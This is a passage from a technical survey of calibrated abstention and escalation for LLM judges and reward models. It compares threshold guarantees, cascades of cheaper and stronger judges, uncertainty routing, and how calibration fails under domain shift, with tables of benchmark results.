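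The final step adds cheaper judges. Mistral-7B, a small open model, evaluates every pair first. GPT-3.5-turbo evaluates the pairs on which Mistral-7B abstains, and GPT-4-turbo evaluates the rest. Jung and colleagues calibrated each judge only on the pairs on which the earlier ones had abstained, allowing each test a failure probability of δ/3. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the three judges' error rates, so it cannot exceed α if none of them does. The chance that at least one test fails is at most 3 × δ/3 = δ. Every judge may abstain, so the proof does not assume that a stronger judge corrects a weaker one's errors.

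Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits into calibration and test items, with δ = 10%. Each cell below shows coverage, then the share of splits in which agreement with humans reached the target.

| Method | Summaries, 90% target | Chatbot Arena, 85% target | Auto-J, 80% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges every pair | 100%; 0% | 100%; 0% | 100%; 0% |
| GPT-4, confidence threshold equal to the target | 89.6%; 42.0% | 95.2%; 0.1% | 72.0%; 2.4% |
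| GPT-4, lowest threshold that meets the target on the calibration set | 57.7%; 47.5% | 60.9%; 54.4% | 42.9%; 56.5% |
| Cascade with tested thresholds | 55.7%; 90.8% | 63.2%; 91.0% | 42.6%; 90.2% |

Chatbot Arena consists of real conversations with chatbots, and Auto-J is a benchmark for judges. The method in the second row takes the judge's confidence at face value. On Chatbot Arena, accepting verdicts with at least 85% confidence almost never produced 85% agreement. The method in the third row makes no allowance for chance, so a threshold that just met the target on labelled items met it on new ones only about half the time. The tested cascade met the target in slightly over 90% of splits, as the theory predicts, with about the same coverage as the method in the third row.

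The savings depend on how many annotators the judge simulates. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of the accepted verdicts, but with five simulated annotators the cascade still cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. One simulated annotator looks like much better value, since it cut the cost to 0.66 times that baseline and lowered coverage only from 63.2% to 60.9%. With a target of 80%, a cascade without GPT-4 covered 68.3% of pairs at about an eighth of GPT-4's cost.

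To check whether the judges declined the right pairs, Jung and colleagues collected three to five human opinions on each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs. On average, 90% of annotators sided with the majority on pairs the cascade judged and 82% on pairs it declined. People therefore disagreed more about the declined pairs, though they still mostly agreed.

### SCOPE and the order of the answers

A judge may prefer whichever response comes first. Its confidence can then be high for a reason unrelated to quality, and its verdict would still pass the threshold. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) deals with this by showing the judge each pair in both orders and averaging the two probabilities.

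Suppose a judge gives response A a 95% chance of being better when A comes first and a 35% chance when it comes second. The method averages these to 65% and treats the verdict as uncertain. If the judge gave A 90% in both orders, the average would stay at 90%. Badshah and colleagues then convert the average into an entropy score, which is highest at 50% and falls steadily towards 0% and 100%. This conversion doesn't change how verdicts rank by certainty, so all the benefit comes from averaging the two orders.

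The benefit of averaging over both orders varied a good deal. With Qwen2.5-14B as the judge on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, it raised AUROC from 0.704 to 0.777. Simulated annotators scored 0.600 on the same test and took more compute. With Llama 3.1 70B, averaging raised AUROC only from 0.741 to 0.744. The judges' stated confidence was useless for ranking, with AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.50 on all three datasets.

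SCOPE also has a different rule for choosing the threshold, which works like a budget. With an error target of 10%, each correct accepted verdict in the calibration set earns 0.1 and each wrong one costs 0.9. The developer takes the loosest threshold at which the judge is at least 1 in credit. With some rearranging, the rule for any target α is

(mistakes + 1) / accepted verdicts ≤ α

The extra 1 allows for the next, unseen verdict being wrong. For a 5% target, 20 accepted verdicts without a mistake are enough, compared with 59 under the Clopper–Pearson bound.

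SCOPE needs fewer labels because its guarantee is weaker. It limits the error rate averaged over all the calibration sets a developer could have drawn, so a stricter threshold from one set can offset one that is too loose from another. *Trust or Escalate* limits how often a calibration set produces a threshold that is too loose. This can happen by chance, since a judge that errs 10% of the time would still get 20 verdicts in a row right about 12% of the time. The stronger guarantee is more useful to a developer who calibrates once and then uses the threshold for months.

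There is also some doubt about the theory. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that loosening a threshold can raise or lower the error rate among accepted answers, because the next answer admitted may be wrong or right. The standard theorem for this type of calibration therefore doesn't directly apply. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge the same irregularity in their rule but base their proof on a different result, so the objection is more a reason for caution than a refutation.

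In their experiments with an error target of 10%, the rule kept the average error over 1,000 random splits between 9.7% and 9.9% for every combination of judge and dataset. The table shows coverage.

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4% | 89.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% | 98.3% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.3% | 93.5% | 58.3% |

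Coverage was highest where the judges hardly needed to abstain. On RewardBench, for example, Qwen2.5-32B was wrong on only 12% of pairs when it judged them all. Tightening the error target from 10% to 5% cut coverage sharply, leaving 1.8% on MT-Bench for the smallest judge and 7.2% for Llama. Since the average errors were so close to 10% under the looser target, many individual splits must have exceeded it.

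Badshah and colleagues report that SCOPE accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as a threshold without the extra 1. The gain must have come from asking in both orders rather than from the rule, because the simpler method also took its confidence from only one order, and adding a safety margin cannot by itself increase coverage.

### From memory, then a search, then abstention

A judge of factual answers may be uncertain because it lacks a fact it could look up. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, by Badshah and colleagues, the judge sees a question and one proposed answer, and first says "True" or "False" from memory. If its token probabilities strongly favour that verdict, the system accepts it. Otherwise, the system searches the web for the question, gives the judge the top three results and asks again. The judge abstains if it still isn't certain enough.

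For example, Qwen3-14B at first accepted the answer that Chad is the North African country with a plain green flag. After reading search results about Libya's former flag, it correctly rejected the answer. The system searches only when confidence in the first verdict is below the threshold, so searching can't correct mistakes made with higher confidence.

The judge now has two thresholds, one for each attempt. When both are fixed in advance, the item determines whether the judge answers from memory, answers after searching or abstains. Each accepted verdict therefore still has a fixed probability of being right, and the Clopper–Pearson bound applies to the two kinds of verdict together.

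The experiments used 2,000 questions from each of four datasets, randomly split 100 times into equal halves for calibration and testing. PopQA has questions about people and things that are often obscure, HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, and Natural Questions contains real search queries. The table shows coverage for Qwen3-14B, the largest judge, on answers from the smaller Qwen3-8B.

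| Questions | Memory only, 20% error target | With search, 20% target | With search, 10% target | With search, 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 87% | 100% | 78% | 21% |
| PopQA | 15% | 100% | 89% | 19% |
| HotpotQA | 35% | 86% | 26% | 2% |
| Natural Questions | 14% | 81% | 5% | 0% |

Average error rates on the test items stayed within the targets, at 12% to 18% with the 20% target and 5% to 9% with the 10% target. Search made the largest difference on PopQA, where it raised the judge's accuracy from 65% to 88% before any abstention. But in a separate analysis with Qwen3-8B as the judge, search results made the judge less certain on 14% to 29% of items, mostly where the pages were only partly relevant or contradicted one another.

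Answers from a stronger model were harder to judge. When Llama 3.1 70B supplied the answers, Qwen3-14B's coverage on HotpotQA at the 20% target fell from 86% to 53%.

Badshah and colleagues also ran the second prompt with no search results in it, and about three quarters of the improvement remained. With Qwen3-8B as the judge on HotpotQA and a 20% target, coverage was 5% from memory, 57% with the empty prompt and 74% with real results. (The paper's text gives a maximum of 7% for versions without retrieval, which contradicts its table.) One possible explanation for the gain without evidence is that an empty evidence section makes the judge more likely to reject answers, which would help if most of them are wrong. A second look was not enough on its own, since asking the judge to check its first verdict raised coverage only to 7%.

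These judges had only 4 to 14 billion parameters, and much larger ones would need to search less often. The method also needs token probabilities. A better confidence signal might help as much as a bigger model. When Badshah and colleagues trained an add-on to Qwen3-8B to predict whether the model's verdicts were correct, coverage on HotpotQA at the 10% target rose from 4% to 44%.

### The price of searching for a threshold

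*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* acknowledges a weakness in its coverage figures. It tried every pair of thresholds that the calibration data offered and kept the one with the highest coverage among those that passed. The 95% guarantee holds for a pair chosen in advance, but not automatically for one selected from many candidates, because luck can affect which pair is selected. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the risk of a threshold selected on calibration data as a separate statistical question from the quality of the confidence score.

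The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of tests. With 1,000 calibration items, each threshold can have up to 1,000 values, which makes up to a million pairs. The permitted failure probability for each pair then falls from 5% to as little as 0.000005%. At that level, certifying an error rate under 5% would take 328 accepted verdicts rather than 59, all of them correct.

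Badshah and colleagues measured what this did to coverage, with Qwen3-8B as both the judge and the source of the answers.

| Questions | 10% target, uncorrected | 10% target, corrected | 20% target, uncorrected | 20% target, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63% | 1% | 100% | 93% |
| PopQA | 87% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 4% | 0% | 74% | 30% |
| Natural Questions | 2% | 0% | 82% | 5% |

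With the correction and a 10% target, this judge abstained on almost every item. The correction is stricter than necessary, because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same items and their tests tend to pass or fail together. Badshah and colleagues expect the coverage that can be properly guaranteed to be much closer to the uncorrected figures. They also found that the uncorrected version kept the average error below the target. However, an average over 100 splits doesn't show whether 95% of them met the target, as the guarantee requires. Jung and colleagues did count the splits that met the target, which makes their results more convincing.

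Developers can avoid most of this penalty by testing the pairs in an order fixed beforehand, as *Trust or Escalate* does with single thresholds. Or they could choose a pair on one set of labelled items and test only that pair on a second set, which requires no correction.

### Several judges and one threshold rule

A panel of judges may give a better confidence signal than any single judge. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*, using panels of three on 1,800 pairs of chatbot replies. Some panels were one model run three times with different prompts and random seeds, and others were three different models.

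Running the same model three times and taking a majority vote raised the share of pairs accepted on MSC, a set of social conversations, from 34.6% for a single run to 49.5%. A panel of three different models sharing one threshold accepted only 36.4%. One model's scores may stay close to neutral while another's range widely, so a threshold that suits the second turns nearly all of the first model's votes into abstentions.

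Calibrating each model separately and then combining their votes accepted 67.0% of the MSC pairs but broke the error limit on all three datasets, because the researchers had tested the models one at a time and then used them as a committee. Cheng and colleagues therefore use the separate thresholds only to set the ratios between the models' thresholds. They multiply all three by a common factor, which they choose by testing the majority vote. This method accepted 46.2% of the MSC pairs within the limit, more than a shared threshold did but fewer than the panel that used one model three times.

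These acceptance rates are not comparable with SCOPE's, because Cheng and colleagues limit mistakes to 10% of all pairs, including those on which the panel abstains. The best panel on MSC accepted 49.5% of pairs and gave wrong verdicts on 9.7% of all pairs, so about 20% of its accepted verdicts were wrong, twice the rate a reader might infer from "10% risk".

### What the guarantee assumes

All of these methods assume that the calibration items and later items come from the same source. A new subject, a different judge or a stronger model writing the answers can break that assumption, and the developer then has to calibrate again. For judges that use web search, the search results can also change. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches about three months later, fewer than half of the pages overlapped, but error rates on both datasets they checked stayed within the targets.

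The labels also have to be right. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* used another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to decide whether each answer matched the reference, so its guarantee is about agreement with that model. If 3% of the labels on accepted items are wrong, the true error rate could be as high as 8% when the certified rate is 5%. Labels that are too strict can reduce coverage. When the paper counted an answer as correct only if its wording matched the reference exactly, Qwen3-14B's coverage on Natural Questions at a 15% target fell from 56% to zero. For *Trust or Escalate* and SCOPE, the label is human preference, so a mistake that most annotators share counts as a correct verdict. SCOPE also removed ties from its data, so its results don't show how the method handles two equally good responses.

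*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) warns against treating such guarantees as certificates of correctness. Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee applies to the average over accepted items, not to any single verdict. Suppose a judge accepts 800 routine items and 200 specialist ones, and gets 20 of the routine items and 80 of the specialist ones wrong. Its overall error rate would be 10%, but a user with a specialist question would face a 40% chance of a wrong verdict. A developer who knows which kinds of item matter can test each kind separately, but needs a separate set of labels for each.

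Averages are especially misleading for an approval judge. Claude Code users approve more than 90% of permission prompts, so a program that approved every action would pass a test for a 10% error rate at full coverage, given enough labelled prompts, without ever stopping anything. To find out whether an approval judge catches dangerous actions, the developer has to test it on dangerous actions alone. If the judge blocked or escalated all 59 actions in such a test, the developer could certify with 95% confidence that it lets through fewer than 5% of actions like them.

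## Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

An ordinary reward model has no way to decline an item. It gives a score to any answer, however unlike its training data. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people preferred one, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the scores r(A) and r(B) into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. A developer could treat a small gap as a reason to abstain, but the gap alone doesn't show whether the answers are so close that people would split between them or the model had too little similar training data to tell them apart. A large gap doesn't prove that the model knows which answer is better, since reward models can pick up on superficial features such as writing style.

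### Noisy preferences and missing data

Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from variation in the labels and epistemic when it comes from too little training data. A stronger judge can help with epistemic uncertainty if it has learned what the reward model hasn't, but it can't remove the disagreement between people that causes aleatoric uncertainty.

One way to tell them apart is to train several reward models and compare their predictions. Suppose three models each give answer A a 50% chance of being preferred. They agree that it is a toss-up. If they give it 10%, 50% and 90% instead, the average is still 50%, but the models have clearly not learned what people prefer here. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods, gives the standard formula, in which p is the probability from each model:

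total variance = variance of p across models + average of p(1 − p)

The total is 0.25 in both cases. When all three models predict 50%, all of it is preference noise. When they disagree, about 0.11 comes from the disagreement and 0.14 from noise.

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, estimated both kinds of uncertainty. Their model outputs a mean and a spread for attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. The spread represents variation in people's ratings. They also trained three copies from different random starting points and took the largest gap between the copies' scores as a sign of ignorance. Both measures rose on numerical calculations, which stood in for unfamiliar material. This helps to catch unfamiliar answers, but it means that the spread reflected more than human disagreement.

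In one training method, Lou and colleagues discarded the more uncertain half of the pairs. In another, they penalised the model for writing answers whose scores were uncertain. Both changes improved the trained model without escalating uncertain items. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) also models preference noise separately from the reward model's lack of knowledge.

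Differences between reward models' scores can be misleading, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two answers' scores. One model might score two answers 2 and 1, and another 7 and 6. Both predict a 73% preference for the first answer, yet their scores for it differ by 5. Lou and colleagues avoided this problem by training on ratings of individual answers, which fix the scale. The ensembles in *RewardUQ* include a penalty that keeps scores centred near zero. None of the methods *RewardUQ* compared was best throughout, and the choice of underlying model mattered more than the method. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to their greater overconfidence.

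### Sending unfamiliar pairs to a reasoning model

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) avoided the scale problem in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* by training a reward model that reads both answers together and directly predicts the gap between them. They built it on Llama 3.1 8B and trained it on 6,766 human preference pairs. If its uncertainty about a pair exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, judges the pair instead.

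The uncertainty measure, called SNGP (spectral-normalised Gaussian process), reflects how far a pair lies from the training data. The model converts the pair into a list of numerical features, φ, and computes

u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ)

Here λ is a scaling constant and Σ is a matrix calculated from the training pairs. The term φᵀΣφ is small when many training pairs had similar features, so u is close to 1 for familiar pairs and grows for unfamiliar ones. A familiar pair on which people would disagree has a low u and stays with the reward model, since DeepSeek-R1 could add little. The model also divides its predicted gap by u, which moves its predictions on unfamiliar pairs towards 50%. This takes one pass through one model, whereas an ensemble needs a pass through each of several models.

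Xu and colleagues compared this routing with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench varies the writing style of right and wrong answers so that style can mislead a judge.

| Benchmark | Share of pairs sent | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
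| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Sending the most uncertain 42.5% of RewardBench pairs gave 86% of the improvement from sending them all. On RM-Bench, sending 44.1% gave 69%. On RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, the combination reached 98.3%, above both the reward model (95.8%) and DeepSeek-R1 (95.5%), which is possible only because the two made different mistakes.

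DeepSeek-R1 took longer to judge the uncertain pairs, so an equal number of calls did not take equal time. On RewardBench, judging the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs took 540 seconds in total, while judging a random 42.5% took 541 seconds. Uncertainty routing still scored higher when the time was matched this way, at 90.6% against 89.1% for random routing.

Xu and colleagues then used the combined system to train another copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 20,000 prompts. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and the system compared them in pairs. Training made an answer more likely if its average lead over the other three was positive. The table shows results on three tests of chat ability. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates adjusted for answer length.

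| Comparisons judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Arena-Hard win rate | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 24.5% | 22.31% | 7.47 |
| None | 28.1% | 25.40% | 7.65 |
| 6.6%, uncertain | 28.9% | 26.28% | 7.65 |
| 6.4%, random | 26.5% | 25.70% | 7.71 |
| 18.3%, uncertain | 29.8% | 26.45% | 7.71 |
| 17.5%, random | 28.5% | 25.98% | 7.45 |

Compared with using the reward model alone, routing 18.3% of comparisons by uncertainty added 1.7 points on Arena-Hard and about 1 point on AlpacaEval. The gain on MT-Bench was tiny, and random routing did as well there with far fewer calls. On Arena-Hard, randomly routing 6.4% of comparisons did worse than routing none. Replacing a few verdicts with more accurate ones seems unlikely to harm training, so differences of a point or two may be partly noise. LLM judges also scored all three tests. The evidence that routing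 improves the verdicts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it improves the model trained on them.

### Accepting a cheap judge's confident verdicts

Decision models, which several companies now offer, return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, which makes them very cheap. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) tested one called JEV, from TypeSafe. It cost $0.044 per thousand judgments, compared with $12.18 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The paper's system accepts JEV's verdict if the highest probability JEV assigns reaches a threshold. Otherwise, GPT-6 judges the item without seeing JEV's answer.

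They showed JEV each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the probabilities. The first two rows below use a threshold of 0.9, which they had chosen on 96 other labelled pairs. The last two rows come from a live test on new sets of questions with checkable answers, with a threshold for each set based on 100 labelled pairs.

| Test pairs | JEV alone | GPT-6 alone | Combined | Escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
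|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 65% | 67% |
| PPE (400) | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, answers by Claude (170) | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

Over the first two rows, the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 at 41% of the cost. The saving shrinks where JEV is weaker. JEV was about as good as GPT-6 when a judge could tell the verdict directly from the text, for example whether a reply refuses a harmful request. GPT-6 was much better when a judge had to work the answer out, scoring 95.9% on logic puzzles to JEV's 68.4%. Across all 350 pairs in the main JudgeBench set, GPT-6 correctly judged 60 of the 75 pairs that JEV got wrong.

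These thresholds don't have the kind of guarantee that Jung and colleagues' cascade has. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, the method used for the first two rows gave a threshold of 0.7, and the combination was 4.8 points less accurate on JudgeBench than GPT-5.6 Sol alone. Only 32 of the 96 labelled pairs came from that benchmark.

A mistake can survive in two ways:

combined error rate = share accepted and wrong + share escalated and still wrong

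On the 270 JudgeBench pairs in the table, the combination made 21 mistakes. The published percentages imply that about 5 were JEV's confident mistakes and the other 16 were GPT-6's mistakes on pairs passed to it. A stricter threshold could have prevented only JEV's 5.

Confident mistakes were more common when style was misleading. On RM-Bench pairs, JEV was wrong in 1.5% of verdicts with at least 90% confidence when the better answer was more elaborate, and in 7.9% when the worse answer was more elaborate. JEV's confidence gave no useful signal on open-ended replies with no reference text, where its AUROC was 0.498. It judged 53.5% of them correctly, with an average confidence of 91%. Passing these items to GPT-5.4 would have cost more and improved accuracy very little, since GPT-5.4 judged 56.0% correctly, with an average confidence of 96%.

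The weaker judge also has to be reasonably competent. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Nandakishore (2026) tested CLM, an open decision model that performed near chance on several benchmarks. Using labelled items to adjust its confidence cut its expected calibration error from as much as 0.40 to at most 0.06, but its AUROC was still only 0.49 to 0.61. To keep 97% of the stronger judge's accuracy, the system had to escalate between 92% and 100% of items. On RewardBench, that gave an accuracy of 85.4%, compared with 84.8% for escalating the same number at random. CLM's adjusted confidence correctly indicated that it was close to guessing, so there was little to gain from accepting its verdicts.

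### When the next judge makes the same mistake

On accepted items, the cheap judge's verdict replaces the one that the stronger judge would have given. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* turns this into a formula for how far the combination can outperform the stronger judge:

gain over stronger judge = share accepted × (cheap judge's accuracy − stronger judge's accuracy on accepted items)

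In Li and colleagues' data, a threshold of 0.9 accepted 77% of 4,850 items. On these, JEV, the cheaper judge, was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6, the stronger one, 94.4%. Passing only the remaining items to GPT-6 therefore raises accuracy over the full set by about 0.2 points compared with using GPT-6 throughout. A larger gain would require JEV to be right more often on the items GPT-6 gets wrong.

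*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* measured how far JEV's errors overlap with those of three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). One test used HealthBench, in which judges decide whether a chatbot's reply to a health question meets a stated criterion and physicians supply the correct verdicts. JEV got 92 items wrong, and the LLM judges repeated those errors 55.8% of the time. If the errors were independent, the expected rate would be 27.5%, based on how often each LLM judge made the same mistake on other items with the same criterion and correct verdict.

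If a system had escalated all 92 of JEV's errors, the three LLM judges would on average have corrected at most 44% of them, whereas GPT-6 corrected 80% on JudgeBench. The difference is not surprising, because the three judges were not clearly better than JEV at this task, though they cost far more. Their accuracy on HealthBench ranged from 70.4% to 79.6%, compared with 77.3% for JEV.

The overlap was greatest where JEV was most confident. On 12 of its most confident HealthBench errors, the LLM judges repeated its answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, when about 10 would be expected. The physicians had been unanimous on 11 of the 12, so human disagreement cannot explain this. On seven other sets of items, mostly rated on graded scales, the judges repeated 96.0% of JEV's most confident errors, when 50.3% would be expected. Here the human raters had disagreed on most of the items that had several raters,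 so some of these "errors" may reflect noisy preferences that no judge could settle.

More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of the confident errors on those seven sets. The LLM judges also repeated 86.5% of the most confident errors of a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider. This may be because a judge is confident when the written criterion seems to point plainly to one answer, and other models reading the same criterion choose that answer too. The human raters may have followed unwritten conventions instead. Similar training data could also produce the overlap, and the study's results are consistent with both explanations.

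On six of the nine sets of items, passing JEV's uncertain verdicts to the best LLM judge still cost only 16% to 48% as much as using that judge for every item, and accuracy was 0.2 to 1.8 points lower. When the researchers used half of the items to set the threshold for escalation and tested it on the other half, no combination that started with JEV beat the best single judge by more than 1.5 points on average.

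### Choosing what to escalate

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the best rule does not simply escalate wherever uncertainty is highest, because it also depends on how well the next judge will do. Let p₁ be the first judge's chance of being right on an item, p₂ the next judge's chance, and c the cost of asking, measured in the same units as a right verdict. Escalation is worthwhile when

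p₂ − p₁ > c

Suppose the first judge has a 55% chance of being right on each of two items, a logic puzzle and an open-ended reply. If the second judge has a 95% chance on the puzzle, escalating adds 40 percentage points. If it has a 56% chance on the reply, escalating adds 1 point, and the reply should go to a person or remain undecided. A single confidence threshold would treat the two items the same. A developer can estimate the second judge's chance of being right by running both judges on labelled items of each kind and counting how many of the first judge's errors the second corrects.

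This rule cannot correct a confident mistake, because the system's estimate of p₁ is already high and the item never reaches the next judge. Also asking a second model about confident verdicts would help where its errors differ from the first model's, but agreement between models is only weak evidence that a verdict is right, as with the coding agents that all expected to succeed at tasks they failed. To find mistakes that the models share, a developer has to check in another way, such as by running the program or having a person review a random sample of accepted verdicts.

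Such checks can take a lot of work when confident errors are rare. On RewardBench, 20 of the 1,130 verdicts that JEV gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so a person would have to check about 56 of them to find one error. On the RM-Bench pairs with a misleadingly elaborate wrong answer, a person would have to check about 13.

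## Thresholds tested on new domains and harder items

Researchers chose and tested nearly all the thresholds described so far on items from the same source. In practice, a judge will also be given new subjects, harder questions and answers from newer models, and a tested threshold's guarantee does not cover these.

Suppose a judge gives 300 verdicts in a familiar subject and 300 in a new one, and states the same confidences in both:

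| Stated confidence | Verdicts in each subject | Wrong, familiar subject | Wrong, new subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 4 | 18 |
| 80% | 100 | 15 | 30 |
| 60% | 100 | 35 | 45 |

The developer will tolerate an error rate of 10%. In the familiar subject, accepting every verdict with at least 80% confidence gives 19 errors in 200, or 9.5%. In the new subject, the same threshold gives 48 errors in 200, or 24%. Even verdicts with 95% confidence are wrong 18% of the time, so the judge should decline the new subject altogether. This can't be detected from its confidence, because it states the same figures as before and its more confident verdicts are still more often right.

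The error rate can also rise when only the mix of items changes. In the earlier example of routine and specialist items, specialist items made up a fifth of those the judge accepted, and its overall error rate was 10%. If they had made up half, the rate would have been 21%, even with the same error rate on each kind of item.

### Choosing a threshold on easy questions

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested changes in difficulty on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice science questions, so this is indirect evidence about judges. Confidence was the probability a model gave its chosen option, and the thresholds were meant to keep the error rate under 10%.

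In one experiment, the calibration set had equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, but half of the test questions were hard. Qwen3-4B's threshold missed the target error rate in 47% of 500 random trials, and Llama 3.1 8B's in 32%. Many of the misses were small, since Qwen's average error rate was 9.9%. The shift in difficulty does not explain every miss, because the same method missed in 9–11% of trials without it, when the guarantee allows 5%. Choosing a separate threshold for each level of difficulty eliminated the misses for these two models. However, a single threshold protected each group about as well when the researchers made it strict enough that the models answered as few questions as they did under the full method, so the separate thresholds helped mainly by setting the right level of caution.

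A harsher experiment used only easy questions for calibration and only hard ones for testing, or the reverse.

| Calibrated on | Tested on | Difficulty defined by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Hard | The model's own confidence | Declined everything |
| Easy | Hard | Another model's confidence | Answered some, 23.3% wrong (Qwen3-4B) |
| Hard | Easy | The model's own confidence | Declined everything |
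| Easy | Easy | The model's own confidence | Answered everything, 0.8% wrong |

The apparent success of abstention in the first row is close to circular, because the questions were sorted by the model's own confidence. "Easy" meant the third of questions on which the model was most confident, and "hard" meant the third on which it was least confident. Suppose every easy question had a confidence above 95% and every hard one was below 70%. A threshold picked from the easy questions' confidences would be at least 95%, so it would exclude every hard question. This would happen even if the model's confidence had nothing to do with whether it was right.

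The second row removes most of this circularity. Qwen3-4B still gave high confidence to some questions that were hard for the other model. It answered these and got 23.3% wrong, more than twice the target, compared with 12.6% when it answers every question in the full set. This case should worry a developer, because the judge gives some hard items as much confidence as easy ones. The figure comes from one small model, and another model's confidence is only a proxy for difficulty.

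In the reverse direction, the model declined easy questions that it could have answered almost perfectly. Salem and colleagues attribute this to an overly strict threshold. But difficulty was defined by the model's own confidence, so any threshold loose enough to accept one hard question would accept every easy one. More likely, no threshold passed the test on the hard questions, so the model had to decline every question.

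A developer can also cause a shift by rewording the prompt. When Salem and colleagues kept Qwen3-4B's threshold but switched to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the error rate rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. Choosing a new threshold with that prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%.

### Moving a judge's confidence to another domain

The most direct test on judges is *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, September 2026), an audit in which 13 models scored answers in eight domains, including maths, reading comprehension, summaries and code. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a small model's answer, and rated the small model's answer from 0 to 1 for correctness. Afrin and Shihab fitted a correction to these scores in one domain and tested it in another. With a second model supplying answers as a check, they ran 1,176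 such transfers.

They tried several corrections. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of a probability by a single number T:

corrected log-odds = log-odds / T

With T = 2, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, so it can also move every score up or down. The table covers the 448 transfers among the eight main judges, all small open models. Negative changes are improvements.

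| Correction | Labels from the new domain | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, fitted on one other domain | 0 | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature, fitted on all other domains | 0 | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt, fitted on one other domain | 0 | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt, adjusted for a new share of correct answers | 0 | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature, fitted on the new domain | 16 | −0.171 | 9% |
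| Platt, fitted on the new domain | 16 | −0.136 | 12% |

Using sixteen labels from the new domain worked better than any correction taken from another domain. Platt scaling probably transfers poorly because the constant it adds partly reflects how many answers were correct in the old domain.

The best correction lowered the average Brier score from 0.414 to about 0.243, which is still barely better than the 0.25 earned by always saying 50%. Much of the gain may have come from moving very overconfident scores towards the middle. Temperature scaling also leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so AUROC stayed at 0.611 and the correction could not help to choose which verdicts to accept. Better probabilities did not guarantee better decisions. With a fixed cutoff of 50%, Platt scaling fitted on other domains cut coverage from 74% to 37% and raised the expected loss from decisions from 0.507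 to 0.728.

Platt scaling fitted on another domain did more harm to better judges. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it made 55% of transfers worse. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the Brier score (lower is better) by 0.052 on average, while fitting it on 16 labels from the new domain lowered the score by 0.052 and made no transfer worse. The Claude result is only suggestive because it comes from one model on 40 items per domain.

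### Why similar accuracy proves nothing

A developer might reuse a correction across two domains that look similar. The audit tested one measure of similarity, the accuracy gap, which is the difference between the domains' shares of correct answers.

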